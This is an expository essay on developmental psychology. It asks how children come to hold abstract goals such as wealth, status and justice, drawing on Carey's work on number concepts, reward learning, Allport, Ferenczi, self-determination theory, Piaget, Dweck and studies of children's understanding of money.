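# How children acquire goals defined over abstract concepts

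## What an abstract goal is, and how its origin could be shown

Adults spend much of their lives pursuing things that a small child cannot think about, such as wealth, rank, a career or a just society. Developmental psychologists disagree about where these goals come from. The goals may develop from simpler things that children visibly want, or appear only when the child acquires the relevant concept.

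Suppose a child called Ruth hoards coins in a biscuit tin at four, saves her pocket money for a bicycle at eight, and wants to be rich at twenty. She may have had one desire that developed over time, or she may have liked shiny discs at four, liked cycling at eight, and picked up a new ambition from her flatmates at twenty. An observer would see the same thing in either case. Researchers have asked a similar question about AI systems, whose concepts also change during training.

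An abstract goal is one that can only be specified using a concept with no fixed look or feel, such as wealth, rank, a career or justice. A childhood proxy is something simpler that a child wants or does, such as collecting coins or winning games, that may be an early form of an adult goal. Calling Ruth's coin tin a proxy therefore leaves open whether it had anything to do with what she wanted at twenty.

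### Concepts, and how children get new ones

*Concepts* (Margolis and Laurence, 2023) explains that thoughts are made up of concepts, which people rely on to sort things, draw inferences, remember and decide. Philosophers still dispute what kind of thing a concept is. The psychologist Susan Carey, in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (2011), treats concepts as symbols in the mind whose meaning depends partly on what they refer to in the world and partly on the inferences they support. On this view, a child can recognise coins and use the word "money" without having the concept of money. This would be true of Ruth, aged four, if she would rather have five pennies than one banknote and has no idea that the contents of her tin could buy a bicycle.

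Abstractness comes in degrees. Borghi and Fernyhough (2023), in *Concepts, abstractness and inner speech*, place concepts along several dimensions. More abstract concepts tend to concern relations, to be further from the senses and to cover things that look very different from one another. Children usually learn them later and mostly through language, and the word itself helps them group the dissimilar examples. *Sociality to Reach Objects and to Catch Meaning* contrasts "table" with "freedom", because tables resemble each other and an adult can point at one, but nobody can point at freedom. Wealth is similar to freedom. A herd of cattle and a bank balance look nothing alike, and whether either makes someone rich depends on prices and on what other people own.

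Children learn new facts all the time, as when Ruth finds out the price of a bicycle. Conceptual change goes further, reorganising a child's ideas so that the child can think something it could not think before. Carey's clearest example is number. Infants can keep about three objects in mind as separate items, and they can tell a large collection from a much larger one. Neither ability lets them think of exactly ten, because the first is limited to three or four items and the second is too approximate to distinguish ten from eleven.

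Shortly after their second birthday, middle-class American children can recite the number words but have little idea what they mean. *Unpacking Number Word Comprehension in Early Childhood* describes Emma, aged two and a half, who counts her three crackers correctly and then hands over all three when her father asks for two. A child at this stage learns what "one" means, then some months later "two", then "three" and sometimes "four". After that, the child no longer learns the numbers one at a time and can soon count out any number on the list. Carey explains this through a process called bootstrapping, in which the memorised list first serves as a placeholder, a string of words in a fixed order with almost no meaning. The child eventually notices that moving one word along the list is like adding one thing to a set, and guesses that this holds all the way up.

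A child can use a word long before having the concept, so an eight-year-old who says she wants to be rich may be using "rich" much as Emma uses "three". It may also be hard to date when a child acquires a concept, even in the case of number, which is the best studied. Carey and Barner (2019), in *Ontogenetic Origins of Human Integer Representations*, put the mastery of counting at about three and a half to four, but they leave open whether it is a moment of insight or one more procedure that the child carries out blindly. Children don't show that they understand every number has another after it until around five and a half. Psychologists also disagree about how new the concept is when it arrives. In a published reply to Carey, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik (2011) argued that the same principles of learning are in place from the beginning and that there is no need to suppose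 a radical discontinuity.

### Wanting a thing as status

Suppose the bicycle Ruth saves for at eight is the red one that all the admired girls at school ride. She wants a thing that confers status, but it does not follow that she wants status itself.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), most theories hold that a desire is for a state of affairs, and one can ask which state of affairs would satisfy it. Someone who wants tea normally wants to drink a cup soon, and merely owning one would not satisfy the desire. To ask the same question about Ruth, we can imagine that the girls she admires switch from bicycles to skateboards over the summer. If Ruth still wants the bicycle, she probably wanted to ride it. If she now wants a skateboard, she wanted something that the bicycle and the skateboard had in common other than how they look or feel.

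Even that would not prove she wants status. She may want whatever the older girls look at and praise, and a child can notice attention and praise without any concept of rank. An experimenter would have to separate the observable signs of status from status itself, which is harder than changing which toys are fashionable.

How much a child must understand in order to want something depends on the theory of desire. The crudest theory holds that to desire an outcome is to be disposed to act in ways that bring it about. A four-year-old who regularly ends up bossing her playmates would then count as wanting dominance, even if she didn't understand what dominance is. Critics object that, by the same reasoning, a person who stutters would want to stutter. A more popular version holds that to desire an outcome is to be disposed to act in ways one believes will bring it about. A theory based on learning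 requires the child to represent the outcome and to learn from it as a reward. Both of these theories require a child to have the concept of an outcome before she can want it, so Ruth cannot want wealth as wealth until she can think about wealth.

### New goals and new means

A new concept may also show a person another way to reach her goals without changing them. When Ruth learns at nine what a savings account is, she wants one only because it would help her buy the bicycle she already wanted.

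Philosophers would call her wish for the account an instrumental desire, because she wants it as a means to something else. An intrinsic desire is a desire for something at least partly for its own sake. A realizer desire falls between the two, since the thing wanted is an instance of what the person already wanted and not merely a means to it. For example, if Ruth has always wanted to outdo her sister, her desire to be richer than her sister is a realizer desire, because being richer is one way of outdoing her.

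At twenty, "I want to be rich" could mean that Ruth wants never to worry about rent, that she wants to beat her sister, or that she wants wealth for itself. One way to find out would be to give her a flat for life, have her sister concede defeat, and see whether she still wants to be rich. The answer may be mixed, because people often want a thing both for itself and for what it brings. Asking her may not help much, because intrinsic desires and realizer desires are hard to tell apart by introspection, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

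### Three accounts and what they predict

On the gradual account, an abstract goal develops in steps from childhood proxies and keeps their force or content. One mechanism is association. A baby wants a full stomach and a dry bottom, and its mother's presence regularly comes before both. On the philosopher Timothy Schroeder's view, learning from reward will then tend to make the baby want its mother's presence for its own sake, even if it hasn't worked out the connection. Coins that lead to sweets could come to matter in the same way, and the psychologist Gordon Allport thought that adult motives often outlive their original purpose through this kind of process.

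According to the concept-gated account, an abstract goal is absent until the child has the concept, and is new when it appears. The account's natural precursor in psychology is Jean Piaget's theory of stages of thinking. The closest idea in philosophy is Michael Smith's proposal that people can reason their way to a new intrinsic desire by coming to believe that they would want something if they were rational.

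The constant-motive account is that one underlying motive is present throughout and new concepts only give it new objects. Its purest form is psychological hedonism, the view that the only innate intrinsic desire is for pleasure. A version closer to Ruth's case would be that she already wanted to come out ahead of other people when she was four, and still did at eight and at twenty.

All three can accept that Ruth could not want wealth as such before she had the concept of wealth, but they disagree about where her desire for it comes from once she has the concept.

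| | Gradual account | Concept-gated account | Constant-motive account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour before the concept | The child works for proxies, which come to resemble the adult goal step by step | The child may collect or compete, but for unrelated reasons | The same motive already drives other behaviour, such as beating playmates |
| Timing of onset | Spread over years, with no clear starting date | Soon after the concept, and tied to it more closely than to age | The motive has no late onset; its new object appears with the concept |
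| Whether early differences predict later ones | Yes, and specifically: keen coin collectors come to care more about wealth | Little, once family background and general temperament are accounted for | Yes, but generally: a strong motive early means a strong one later, whatever its object |
| Teaching the concept early | Little effect unless the child already cares about a proxy | The goal appears early | The existing motive takes up the new object early |
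| People who acquire the concept late | The goal builds slowly, or starts strong only where proxies came before it | The goal is absent until the concept arrives, then appears | The motive was strong all along and now shifts to the new object |

Timing alone cannot distinguish the concept-gated account from the constant-motive account, because both imply that Ruth starts talking about being rich when she learns what it means. Evidence of what she wanted before then would distinguish them. The gradual and constant-motive accounts both imply that early differences persist, so the test between them is whether coin collecting predicts an interest in wealth in particular or only competitiveness in adulthood. Different goals may also develop differently, even in one person, who could have come to love money gradually but formed political goals on learning a concept at fifteen.

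Early teaching seems to be the cleanest test because an experimenter controls when it happens, but children can complete a lesson without acquiring the concept. Carey and colleagues taught 60 children who had recently mastered counting to say which of two pictures showed "ten" animals. All of them learned the training pictures, but they did no better than chance with new animals in new arrangements. In other work that Carey and Barner review, researchers trained children on the rule that the next number word means one more. Only those who had mastered counting improved, although the others had started with an equal grasp of the rule. So if children don't wish for wealth after a lesson about it, the most likely reason may be that they didn't acquire the concept. An experimenter would need to test for the concept on unfamiliar cases before drawing any conclusion about goals.

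Some people do acquire concepts late, at least for number. Children in industrialised countries typically pass a standard counting test by the age of four. Tsimane' children in Bolivia learn to count much later, according to *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition in an indigenous Amazonian group* (Boni, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2022), a study of 100 of them aged 4 to 11. But people who acquire a concept late usually differ in other ways too. Tsimane' children may get most of their mathematics from school and little at home. *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* reports that deaf and hard-of-hearing children who met their first language late have difficulty even with small quantities, which hearing children handle before they can count. Someone who learned late what a career is might likewise have missed much more than that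 concept.

### What a childhood proxy would have to show

Someone who points to Ruth's coin tin as the origin of her ambition could be making any of three claims: that her interest in coins was visible at four, that it helped to cause her later wish to be rich, or that it settled the content of that wish, so that an observer of the tin could have predicted she would want wealth rather than rank or safety. One of these claims can be true without the others, as research on number concepts shows. The approximate sense of quantity is visible in infants and correlates, weakly but reliably, with children's arithmetic, so many researchers took it for the source of number concepts. Carey and Barner, who reserve the term "ontogenetic origin" for an early structure that plays a causal role in development, argue that the approximate sense is not an origin of number concepts because it contains no notion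 of a next number. On their account, the ability to track three or four separate objects does play a causal role, but it cannot express "ten" either. A proxy could likewise help to cause the adult goal while giving an observer little basis for predicting what that goal will be.

Early and late behaviour can, on the other hand, be connected even when they look different. Petersen (2024), in *Reexamining Developmental Continuity and Discontinuity in the 21st Century*, builds on the psychologist Jerome Kagan, who separated the form of a behaviour from the reason for it. The form can change while the reason stays the same, because children find better ways to get what they want and because adults stop tolerating the old ones. Kagan and Howard Moss found that girls who had frequent tantrums between six and ten tended to become women who were less dependent on others and more motivated in school.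 They interpreted both as resistance to the conventional female role. Similarly, a four-year-old who grabs her brother's coins and a twenty-year-old who bargains over her salary could want the same thing. The same behaviour can also have different reasons at different ages. A baby cries from hunger, while an eight-year-old cries to get out of a restriction. Ruth might likewise save money at eight and at twenty for unrelated reasons.

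An early behaviour can predict a later one even if the same motive does not lie behind both, and Petersen gives three other explanations. First, the two may have developed side by side. Suckling and feeding in rats are both present early and depend on unrelated mechanisms, although suckling appears to turn into feeding as the rats grow up. Second, the early behaviour may have set off a chain of consequences. Ruth's tin might have led her parents to open a savings account, which led to an interest in finance and then to friends who talked about money. The tin would then be a cause of her ambition, but none of the desire she had at four would have survived in that ambition, and the gradual account requires that some of it did. Third, something else may have produced both behaviours. Kagan and colleagues found that attentive infants had higher IQ scores years later, but the association disappeared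 once they took the family's social and economic position into account. Similarly, a household that is anxious about money could lead a child to hoard coins and to be ambitious at twenty, without the hoarding contributing to the ambition.

Petersen finds little evidence that anyone has demonstrated a single motive persisting as its form changes, although many studies have considered the possibility. A cross-sectional study, which compares people of different ages at one time, cannot demonstrate this because it doesn't follow anyone as they age. A longitudinal study, which measures the same people repeatedly as they age, can do more, but it usually finds that people kept their rank. For example, those who saved most at eight still save most at twenty. That could be true even if each of them now saves for a different reason.

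## Theories of how new goals form

Ruth's desire for coins at four may have contributed to her wish for wealth at twenty. Psychologists have proposed several ways this could happen, and the simplest is that she learned from reward.

### Learning from reward

A conditioned reinforcer is a thing with no value of its own that a person or animal comes to work for because it has led to something valued. Money is the usual example, and experimenters have got both animals and children to work for tokens that they could exchange for food. A simple rule describes how the value of such a thing changes with each experience:

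V ← V + α(γR − V)

V is the value the learner currently gives the coin, and R is the value of the reward the coin leads to. The discount γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes a reward worth less if the learner has to wait for it. The part in brackets is the error, which is the difference between what the coin turned out to be worth and what the learner expected. The learning rate α (alpha), also between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that error the learner corrects each time.

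Suppose that coins mean nothing to Ruth at first, so their value V is 0, and that each coin buys food with a value of R = 1. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9. After the first purchase, V is 0 + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0) = 0.45. After the second it is 0.45 + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.45) = 0.675, and after the third it is 0.7875. Each purchase halves the gap between V and 0.9, so V approaches 0.9. If the shop then stops taking coins, R falls to 0 and V halves with each failed attempt, from 0.7875 to about 0.39, 0.20 and 0.10.

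Value can also pass along a chain. If Ruth learns to swap a token for a coin, the coin's value of 0.9 takes the place of R, and the token's value approaches 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With more links, a person could in principle come to value things only distantly connected to food, which is one way the gradual account could explain how valuing sweets leads to valuing wealth.

However, V can only be the value of something the learner can tell apart from other things. If Ruth at four thinks of coins as shiny discs, a brass button that looks like a coin will immediately have a coin's value for her, and a banknote will have none. Buying sweets won't teach her to value wealth, however often she does it, because she has no concept of wealth whose value the purchases could update. Shard theory, an account of value formation held by some AI researchers, starts from the same restriction.

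At some point Ruth forms the concept of wealth, and realises that coins, notes and bank balances are all the same sort of thing. The rule doesn't determine what value the concept has at that moment. It could start at zero, as the coin did, and rise as she experiences being better or worse off. It could inherit the value of the coins and notes that fall under it, in which case the gradual account would be right about her. Or she could work out its value by thinking about what wealth would let her do. She might then want to be rich within a day of understanding what that means, even if she had never cared about coins.

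The rule also seems to get some human behavior wrong. It implies that a coin can never be worth more than the best thing it buys, yet some misers go hungry rather than spend their money. For similar reasons, the psychologists Stephen Lea and Paul Webley have compared money to a drug as well as a tool. *To What Extent Memory Could Contribute to Impaired Food Valuation* points out that learning by small updates is also slow and rather rigid, because it takes repeated experience with the same thing. Such learning may be enough for coins, but people also spend years training for careers they have never had.

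People may not even learn about simple rewards in this way. *Reminders of past choices bias decisions for reward in humans* compared the usual model, in which people keep something like a running average of past rewards, with one in which they recall individual occasions. The second model fitted people's choices better, even in a task that researchers had designed to bring out the first. So Ruth may value coins because she remembers one wonderful afternoon at the sweet shop. This challenges the running average more than the restriction, since Ruth can't come to value wealth by remembering that afternoon either unless she can think about wealth.

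### Motives that outlive their purpose

In 1937, many psychologists traced every adult motive to a few instincts that everyone shares. William McDougall, for instance, thought that a collector's enthusiasm for bric-a-brac came from the parental instinct. Allport's *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, published that year, argued instead that adult motives, such as the miser's, grow out of earlier ones and then stop depending on them, as a tree stops depending on its seed. Allport called the remaining bond "historical, not functional".

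A person can first want something as a means to an end and later want it for its own sake. A sailor may first go to sea to earn a living, then long for the sea more than ever years later, when he is a wealthy banker. A miser who learned thrift when he was poor may keep hoarding long after he has enough. A good craftsman can't bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when careful work earns him no praise and costs him money. Ruth might want coins for sweets at four, and still want money at twenty when she no longer likes sweets.

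Allport also cited experiments in which rats that had learned a habit while hungry often kept it up after eating their fill. In another study he cited, an experimenter irritated rats' ears with collodion, a sticky liquid, twice, four days apart. A month after the first application, the ears looked normal under a microscope, but the rats were still cleaning them far more than untreated rats did. These results show that behaviour can outlast its cause. But a rat can scratch a healed ear without wanting anything, so I would give the sailor's case more weight. That case has another explanation, though. The sailor may have liked danger and open air from the beginning, and the wages may only have led him to take the job.

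McDougall objected to an earlier version of the idea. If means can turn into ends, he argued, then walking, talking and getting dressed should become passions, because people practise them to perfection. Allport accepted the objection and revised the theory, proposing that only unfinished skills and pursuits are motivating in themselves. Toddlers who are learning to walk do it for its own sake, and new drivers are keen to drive, but once these skills are automatic, people use them only as means to other ends. Craft, science and love are never finished, so they can hold a person's interest for life. The pursuit of wealth seems to fit too, since no sum of money completes it. Allport admitted exceptions, such as people who simply enjoy a walk or a chat.

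Critics often object that functional autonomy names the change without explaining it. Ruth needed coins to get sweets, but she also had to put on her shoes, walk to the shop and charm the shopkeeper. Allport's amendment rules out the shoes and the walk as new goals, because she would soon master them, but it doesn't rule out charming people, which nobody perfects. We still couldn't predict whether she would grow up to love money, to love winning people over, or neither.

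Functional autonomy has a further gap for abstract goals, because it describes desires whose object stays the same. The sailor longs for the sea he once worked on, and the miser hoards the coins he once needed. The theory could therefore explain why Ruth still likes coins at twenty, but not how a liking for coins would turn into a wish for wealth, most of which she would never hold in her hand.

### From mud to money

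Psychoanalysts tried to explain how the object of a desire changes. Freud had claimed that tidy, stubborn and stingy adults had often enjoyed holding back their stools as babies. In *Ontogénesis del interés por el dinero* (the Spanish edition of an essay on how interest in money develops), the Hungarian psychoanalyst Sándor Ferenczi (1914) set out the steps he thought led from the infant's pleasure to the adult's traits.

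In Ferenczi's theory, the stools that a baby holds back are its first savings and among its first toys. As the child grows and adults teach it to be clean, it becomes disgusted by one property of the plaything after another, and each time its pleasure moves to something similar that lacks that property. When the smell disgusts it, the child turns to mud, which has none. When it comes to dislike wet and sticky things, it turns to sand, and later to pebbles, which are hard and clean as well as dry. Next come marbles, buttons and fruit stones, which children collect and also trade as a primitive currency. Then come coins, which are cleaner still, and which shine and clink. Finally, as the child becomes more logical, its interest spreads to banknotes, shares and bank books.

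Ferenczi thought this explained only part of people's interest in money, since they also want it for practical reasons. His evidence for the non-practical part came from watching children and treating patients. Children like to fill the holes they dig in sand with water, which he took as a partial return to mud. Some adults will sign away a large sum on paper but hate to part with small change. One patient liked bright copper coins so much that he swallowed them and searched his stools for them afterwards, because they came out shinier.

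This is the boldest of the proxy theories. It implies that Ruth's interest in money was visible before she could walk, that this interest helped cause her adult ambition, and that it explains why she wants money in particular. The theory also seems to predict that babies who hold back their stools will become keener savers than other babies.

Ferenczi thought that the same early interest in excrement could produce someone clean and miserly or, if it stayed closer to its original form, someone extravagant who doesn't mind dirt. He also traced a love of perfume to this interest, turned into its opposite. A spendthrift would then fit the theory about as well as a miser, and it is hard to say what kind of adult would not fit it. Many of the observations also have simpler explanations. Children may collect pebbles because pebbles are easy to find, and Ferenczi himself noted that children prize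 coins partly because adults respect them and because coins buy things.

Even if Ferenczi's account is right up to the coin, the goal becomes abstract only in the step from coins to shares, because a share certificate looks and feels nothing like a coin. Ferenczi covers this step in one sentence, attributing it to the growth of logical thought. So even in the boldest proxy theory, the child has to acquire a concept at the point where the goal becomes abstract.

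### Taking over other people's values

Ruth may want to be rich mainly because the people around her think being rich is important. Internalization is the process by which a person adopts as their own a value that others first urged on them. The American psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed the best-known theory of internalization as part of their broader self-determination theory.

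Deci and Ryan (2000), in *The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits*, propose that people have three innate psychological needs, which are to feel effective (competence), to feel that their actions are their own (autonomy), and to feel connected to other people (relatedness). In their view, children don't learn these needs from their families or cultures, and *Studying Motivation in ADHD* adds that people benefit from satisfying them even if they don't consciously value them. Someone has to persuade a child that saving money matters, because it isn't one of these needs. Ryan and Deci (2000), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations*, distinguish four degrees to which such persuasion can succeed.

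Suppose Ruth's father wants her to save half her pocket money. At first she does it because he will stop the money if she doesn't, which Ryan and Deci call external regulation. Later he no longer checks, but she would feel guilty if she spent it all. This is introjection, in which she puts the pressure on herself but still feels it as pressure. In identification, she agrees that saving matters, perhaps because she wants to be able to choose where she lives. In the last step, integration, she has fitted saving together with the other things she cares about, such as being generous to her friends. Ryan and Deci still class her motive as extrinsic at this point, because she saves for what it brings and not because she enjoys saving.

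The differences matter because children who behave the same way now may behave differently later. Deci and Ryan (2008) group motives into controlled ones, which a person feels pressured by, and autonomous ones, which a person acts on willingly. They argue that the kind of motivation a person has generally predicts more about how their life goes than the amount does. Two girls might save equally hard at twelve, but we would expect the one who fears her father to stop sooner after she leaves home.

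A child doesn't have to go through the steps in order. She can take up a new value at any of them, depending on her past experience and situation, so the steps are mainly a way of classifying motives. According to Ryan and Deci, a person moves towards integration when the people urging the value also meet her needs. She is more likely to make it her own if she feels close to them, can do what they ask, and gets a reason and some choice. Threats and bribes tend to leave her at external regulation or introjection.

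Ruth could reach introjection with very little understanding. At six, she could feel guilty about an empty money box without knowing what savings are for, a bit like Emma, who could recite the number words before she knew what they meant. Identification requires more, because Ruth can't agree that saving is worthwhile without some idea of what it achieves. A child may therefore take on the force of a value before its content. I don't know of anyone who has shown this for wealth, but if it is true, the gradual account is right about the force and the concept-gated account is right about the content.

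Self-determination theory is less able to explain ambitions that nobody encouraged. Some children of contented teachers grow up wanting to be rich, and some heirs become socialists. Deci and Ryan can reply that people whose needs went unmet in childhood sometimes pursue wealth or fame as a substitute. But if both loving and cold families can lead to ambition, by different routes, the theory needs to predict which children will take which route. It also risks explaining every goal as a way to meet a need. *Achievement Goals* (Butera, Dompnier and Darnon, 2024) describes people's goals about doing well as a link between the basic need for competence and the value that society places on achievement. That sounds right for a girl who wants top marks, but one could say something similar about nearly anything a person might be good at.

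### Ideals and life plans

Unlike these theories, Piaget and Inhelder (1958) give concepts the main role in *The Growth of Logical Thinking from Childhood to Adolescence*. They describe formal operations, the ability to reason about what is possible as well as what is actual, which they thought develops from about age eleven or twelve.

In one task, a child gets a string and some weights and has to find out what makes a pendulum swing faster. The answer is the length of the string. A younger child often changes the length and the weight together and concludes that the weight matters. An adolescent is more likely to think of the possible causes first, then change one while keeping the rest the same. She treats the pendulum in front of her as one case among several she could have set up.

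Piaget and Inhelder thought that adolescents then apply the same ability to society and to themselves. A nine-year-old who is furious that her brother got the bigger slice of cake already knows about fairness between people, but to understand the idea of a just society she would have to imagine arrangements that don't exist and compare them with the existing one. In their view, children can't understand or feel ideals like social justice, apart from occasional glimpses. Feelings about such ideals begin at about thirteen to fifteen and add to the child's existing feelings about particular people. The adolescent also starts to see herself as a future adult and makes a life plan, often together with a grand scheme for improving the world. The scheme tends to become more modest when she gets a job.

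This is close to a pure statement of the concept-gated account, but it leaves open why understanding an idea would make someone care about it. Ruth could understand at fourteen that taxes might be fairer without caring whether they are. Piaget and Inhelder answer partly that thought and feeling develop together, and partly that adolescents badly want to take up adult roles. The second part weakens the case for a new goal, because the wish to count as an adult may be an old wish to be important, now directed at politics, as the constant-motive account would hold.

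A thirteen-year-old's body, school and friends are also changing while her reasoning changes, so a new interest in politics at that age could have several causes. Career goals seem to start earlier, since in Linda Gottfredson's theory of occupational choice children rule out jobs in primary school. Many adults do badly on formal reasoning tasks, at least outside subjects they know well, but still have careers and political views. Most abstract goals may not require formal operations, and a child may only need a decent idea of what doctors do to want to be one.

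### Needs, and valuing what one has never tried

The psychologist Carol Dweck tried to bring needs and concepts into one theory in *From needs to goals and representations* (2017). In her theory, a child is born with some basic needs and pursues goals that might satisfy them. The child forms beliefs, emotional associations and habits of action from what happens, and these shape the goals it sets next. For example, a toddler who wants to be accepted and gets laughed at for crying may come to believe that crying drives people away, and start trying to look brave.

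In Carol Dweck's theory, the basic needs are for acceptance, predictability and competence, and other needs emerge from combinations of these. According to *The unexplored territory of aesthetic needs*, the need for trust, which combines acceptance and predictability, appears late in the first year, followed by a need for control in the second year and then a need for esteem. Dweck treats esteem and status together as a combination of acceptance and competence. According to *Carol Dweck's new theory on the foundations of personality* (Progress Focused, 2017), they come later because they require more self-awareness and the ability to compare oneself with a norm.

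In Dweck's theory, then, wanting status depends on a new way of thinking, as the concept-gated account holds, but also on needs present from birth. A small child's need for esteem is presumably much vaguer than an adult's wish for rank. At three, Ruth might want her mother to admire her tower without knowing that people form hierarchies.

Dweck's earlier research with Gail Heyman and Kathleen Cain may include a childhood proxy. Older children often give up when they fail at a task, especially if they believe that intelligence is fixed and that failing shows they are stupid. Among kindergarten children, 94% showed little concern about making mistakes. But when an adult criticised the mistake, 39% showed at least part of the older children's reaction. Many of them said they felt they were bad, and they could no longer correct the mistake even when the solution was obvious. Many of the same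 children believed that a bad child stays bad.

Dweck (2017), in *The Journey to Children's Mindsets*, calls this an early form of the whole later pattern, with goodness in place of intelligence. The change of topic makes sense. According to *Intelligence, Education, & Motivational Development*, young children overestimate what they can do and become more realistic in middle childhood, as their thinking develops and school compares them with their classmates. Dweck says it is unknown to what extent the five-year-olds who feared being bad became the ten-year-olds who feared being stupid. If they did, one fear may have grown into the other, or both may have come from a strong need for acceptance.

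Any theory that begins with needs has to justify its list. Deci and Ryan list three needs and Dweck lists seven, but only competence appears under the same name in both sets of basic needs. Allport complained in 1937 that psychologists' lists of basic motives differed suspiciously. Theorists can also use a need as broad as acceptance to explain a goal they didn't predict.

Dweck's cycle depends on experience, so, like the reward rule, it has difficulty explaining how people make choices about things they have never experienced. *Cortical and Hippocampal Correlates of Deliberation during Model-Based Decisions* (Bornstein and Daw, 2013) gives the examples of planning a route on a mental map and choosing a chess move by predicting the opponent's reply. In both, people use what they know about how one thing leads to another, even if that knowledge had nothing to do with reward when they learned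 it.

The neuroscientists Helen Barron, Raymond Dolan and Timothy Behrens (2013) studied how people value something new. They invented 13 foods, each combining two familiar ones that their volunteers had never tasted together, such as tea jelly and an avocado and raspberry smoothie. In a brain scanner, nineteen adults chose between these foods without having tried any of them, and they later bid for them in an auction. They had preferences, although under the reward rule they should have had none, because each food would start from zero. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, tracked the value of the food they chose.

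To find out where the values came from, the researchers had the volunteers imagine one food after another, because brain cells respond less to something they have just responded to. The response to tea jelly was weaker just after tea than just after avocado, both in the medial prefrontal cortex and in the hippocampus, which is important for memory. This suggests that people imagined tea jelly by recalling tea and jelly together. The effect was strongest early in the session and then faded, although people kept valuing the foods, so they may have stored the new value instead of building it each time. In a second group, who had tasted each food once, the effect was weaker from the start.

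If concepts work in the same way, a new one could have value for a child as soon as she learns it. When Ruth learns what being rich means, she may combine the ideas of a nice flat, no worries about rent and her sister's envy, and immediately want to be rich. But the value of the parts doesn't determine the value of the whole. The researchers had picked foods whose ingredients each volunteer liked, and some volunteers still thought little of the combinations.

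I would also be careful about generalizing from jelly to wealth, because the participants were adults combining two flavours they already knew. Conceptual change, as Carey describes it, gives a child something she could not have built from her earlier ideas. A child may be able to imagine a big house by combining things she has seen, but she may not be able to imagine justice this way. If she can't, it is less clear where its value to her would come from.

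### Where the theories stand

Conditioned reinforcement is the clearest mechanism for the gradual account, provided that a new concept acquires the value of the things it covers. Allport also fits the gradual account, although he thought the original motive disappears while the person keeps pursuing its object. He firmly rejected the constant-motive account. Ferenczi's sequence from mud to coins is gradual, but the same pleasure drives every step, so his account is essentially a constant-motive one.

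Self-determination theory holds that people have constant needs but also take on values from others, which they gradually make their own. For Piaget and Inhelder, new goals depend mainly on acquiring new concepts, though the adolescent's wish to be an adult also contributes. Dweck's account is closer to the view that new goals arise from constant motives, but she holds that some of the motives themselves have to develop.

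Barron and colleagues' result makes the accounts harder to tell apart, without favouring any of them. A goal that appears the day after a child learns a concept looks like good evidence for the concept-gated account, but it could appear just as suddenly if all its value came from things the child already loved. To test this, an experimenter would have to measure what children care about before teaching them the concept, and then check whether those who cared most about its parts want the new thing most on the first day.

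## Interviews on what children understand about money and politics

The three accounts of abstract goals differ on what happens when a child acquires the relevant concept, so testing them requires knowing roughly when children acquire it. For money and politics, most of the evidence comes from interviews with children.

### Coins, shops and change

The sociologist Anselm Strauss interviewed 141 children aged 4 to 13 about money, publishing the work between 1950 and 1954. The sociologist Howard Becker describes the interviews in *Children's Conceptions of Money*. They began as a test in which interviewers asked which of two piles of coins would buy more, and what a dime would be worth if it were as big as a nickel. (A dime is worth ten cents and a nickel five, but the nickel is larger.) Strauss found the answers so interesting that he added questions about a candy shop, such as how the shopkeeper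 pays his helpers and why he sells candy for five cents when it cost him three.

The youngest children matched coins by number. They might pay four coins for four objects or, when playing shopkeeper, hand back two coins to a customer who had paid with two. In one game, Jane, the shopkeeper, gave Peter a quarter, he gave her two pennies, and she handed him a large candy, saying that each of them had to pay. Peter wandered off, remembered that a large candy costs a quarter, ran back to give Jane the quarter, and took back the pennies.

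At about five and a half, children knew that customers and shopkeepers give each other money, but not that the shopkeeper is giving change. At about six and a half, they thought that things are worth a particular amount and that money passes from the customer to the shopkeeper to the maker. Later they understood credit, and realised that a shopkeeper can sell goods before paying for them.

In the 1970s, the Italian psychologists Anna Emilia Berti and Anna Silvia Bombi interviewed 100 children aged 3 to 8. Kincsesné Vajda's *Economic socialization* lists the six stages they found. The last column below adds an invented example of each stage.

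| Stage | What the child thinks | What Ruth might do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Has no idea of paying and doesn't recognise money | Walk out of the shop with the sweets |
| 2 | People have to pay, but any money buys anything | Offer a penny for a bicycle |
| 3 | Some kinds of money are different from others | Insist on using a particular coin, without knowing what it will buy |
| 4 | Money can be too little | Put the big bar of chocolate back |
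| 5 | Each thing has a price, and the customer must pay exactly that | Think she can't buy a three-penny sweet with a five-penny coin |
| 6 | The shopkeeper gives change | Pay with the larger coin and wait |

Young children often judge value by size or number. *The Development of Socioeconomic Cognition in Childhood* (King, Emery and colleagues, 2025) reviews research showing that preschoolers may think a hundred pennies are worth more than a dollar, or a nickel more than a dime. They know that adults buy things with money, but may think an adult who runs out can just ask the bank for more. One child told Berti and Bombi that a lettuce costs more than a chicken because there is more of it.

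Children seem to learn about coins in a fairly fixed order. In *Socialization, Logical Reasoning, and Concept Development in the Child*, Strauss and Schuessler (1951) tested children on recognising coins, comparing their value and making change. Children who passed a hard question had usually passed the easier ones too, so the researchers could predict at least 90% of the answers on each test from a child's rank. Working-class and middle-class children followed much the same order. Some children gave correct answers without fully understanding them. Some who had learned that a nickel is five cents thought it had five pennies inside. Another child said that a stick of gum cost one cent, then two cents when the interviewer broke it in half, and three when the interviewer tore one of the halves.

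According to Becker, Strauss thought that each new idea changed the meaning of the ideas a child already had, so an eight-year-old means something different by "money" than a five-year-old does. This resembles conceptual change, but it happens over years, which makes the accounts harder to test. A goal that depends on such a concept could develop slowly even if the concept-gated account is right.

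### Wages, profit and banks

Children know what shops do long before they know how shops make money. According to Kincsesné Vajda, children of six to eight see buying and selling as a ritual with no further purpose. Between eight and ten, they realise that the shopkeeper has to buy the goods first, but they often do not realise that customers' money pays for them, or that the shopkeeper must charge more than he paid. They put these ideas together at about ten or eleven. Some of the children Strauss interviewed knew that the shopkeeper charges more, but thought he did so because he needed the money. One suggested that customers might pay the extra because they felt sorry for him.

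Wages also puzzle children. Berti and Bombi and several other researchers met children who thought that people have to pay to get a job, or that the money for wages comes from the government or a bank. Children gave such answers until about age ten or eleven.

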